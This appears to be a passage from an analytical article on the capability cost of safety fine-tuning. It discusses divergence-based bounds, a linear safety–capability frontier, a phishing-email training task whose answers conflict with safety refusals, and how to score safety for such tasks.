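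When the safety and task data share some prompts, the upper bound on the gap depends on how much their answers to those prompts differ. Suppose the safety data refuses shared prompts 90% of the time and the task data answers them 90% of the time. The divergence is then 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76. With λ = 1, the gap is at most 0.018 if shared prompts make up 1% of the safety data, and at most 0.88 if they make up half. The conflict is greatest when the task data never refuses, but the divergence is then infinite and the bound gives no information.

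This is only an upper bound, so a high ceiling doesn't prove that the model must lose anything. The assumptions are also demanding:

- One set of weights must be able to match both datasets at once, apart from the shared prompts. Chen and colleagues assume only that the model can produce each kind of answer, which is weaker than what the proof uses. A small adapter may not be able to do it.
- Training must find the exact minimum, whereas a provider stops after a few passes over a finite file.
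- Only identical prompts count as overlap. A real model generalizes, so learning to refuse one question about explosives changes its answers to similar questions in a chemistry course.

Chen and colleagues' experiments show that generalization matters. They trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general instruction dataset that stood in for safety data, and then on other datasets. The capability gap was smallest for code editing, which has little in common with Orca, and larger for Alpaca, which covers similar topics. This broadly agrees with the bound, but the datasets are similar in topic and do not necessarily share identical prompts. The experiments also measured loss on training data, not refusals or task accuracy.

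They also analyze limits on the distance between the new weights and the aligned ones, and find that the bound on safety loosens as the allowed distance grows. A companion result gives a minimum improvement on the task that doesn't shrink with the distance. This can't be right for very tight limits, since a model can't improve if its weights can't change. The proof works only if the limit leaves room for one full gradient step. In their experiments, limiting the distance restricted learning more than adding safety data did, which is consistent with the heavy losses from penalties on drift.

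Proving a true trade-off would require a matching lower bound. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) derives a tight frontier between safety and capability, assuming that a model represents both linearly. The frontier depends on the angle between the safety direction and the space of capability directions. The rate at which capability is lost is a squared projection, much like the squared cosine for a single step. Within this linear model, there is some trade-off unless the angle is a right angle. However, the result concerns a model's internal representations and doesn't give the accuracy a customer would lose in fine-tuning.

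### Tasks whose correct answers resemble harmful content

Sorting film reviews or solving arithmetic problems never requires an answer that safety training forbids. Any conflict between these tasks and safety arises because the same weights store both abilities, and a better method or a larger adapter might avoid it. The results for SafeGrad and SPF suggest that the unavoidable loss of accuracy on such tasks is close to zero.

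Now suppose a security company wants a model that writes sample phishing emails for staff training. The provider's safety data pairs "Write a phishing email" with a refusal, and the customer's file pairs the same prompt with an email. Let q be the probability that the model complies. If the prompt is equally common in both datasets, training minimizes

−log q − λ log(1 − q)

The minimum is at q = 1/(1 + λ), so with λ = 1 the model complies half the time. With only these two possible responses, raising q lowers 1 − q, so the gradients point in exactly opposite directions (their cosine is −1), and surgery would remove the entire task gradient. No optimizer can avoid this loss, because the two datasets give different answers to the same question.

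However, the provider can make the two prompts differ by adding a system prompt that identifies the verified security company and leaving it out of the safety examples. This removes the overlap in Chen and colleagues' bound, so the model can in principle answer the customer and refuse everyone else. Whether it learns to separate such similar prompts is an empirical question, and anyone who can copy the system prompt gets the same answers as the customer.

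Many tasks fall between these cases. A model that labels messages as toxic reads harmful text but only outputs a label, so the task doesn't conflict with refusing to write such text. Zhang and colleagues included toxicity detection when they tested fixed mixtures of safety and task losses, and found that the best mixture differed considerably between tasks. Neither their main accuracy results for SPF nor those for SafeGrad include such a task.

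Testing the phishing case would also require a different safety score. A classifier that marks every phishing email as unsafe would count each of the customer's correct answers as a failure, so no model could score well on both task accuracy and safety. The provider would have to decide which of this customer's requests the model should answer, then score safety on the rest.
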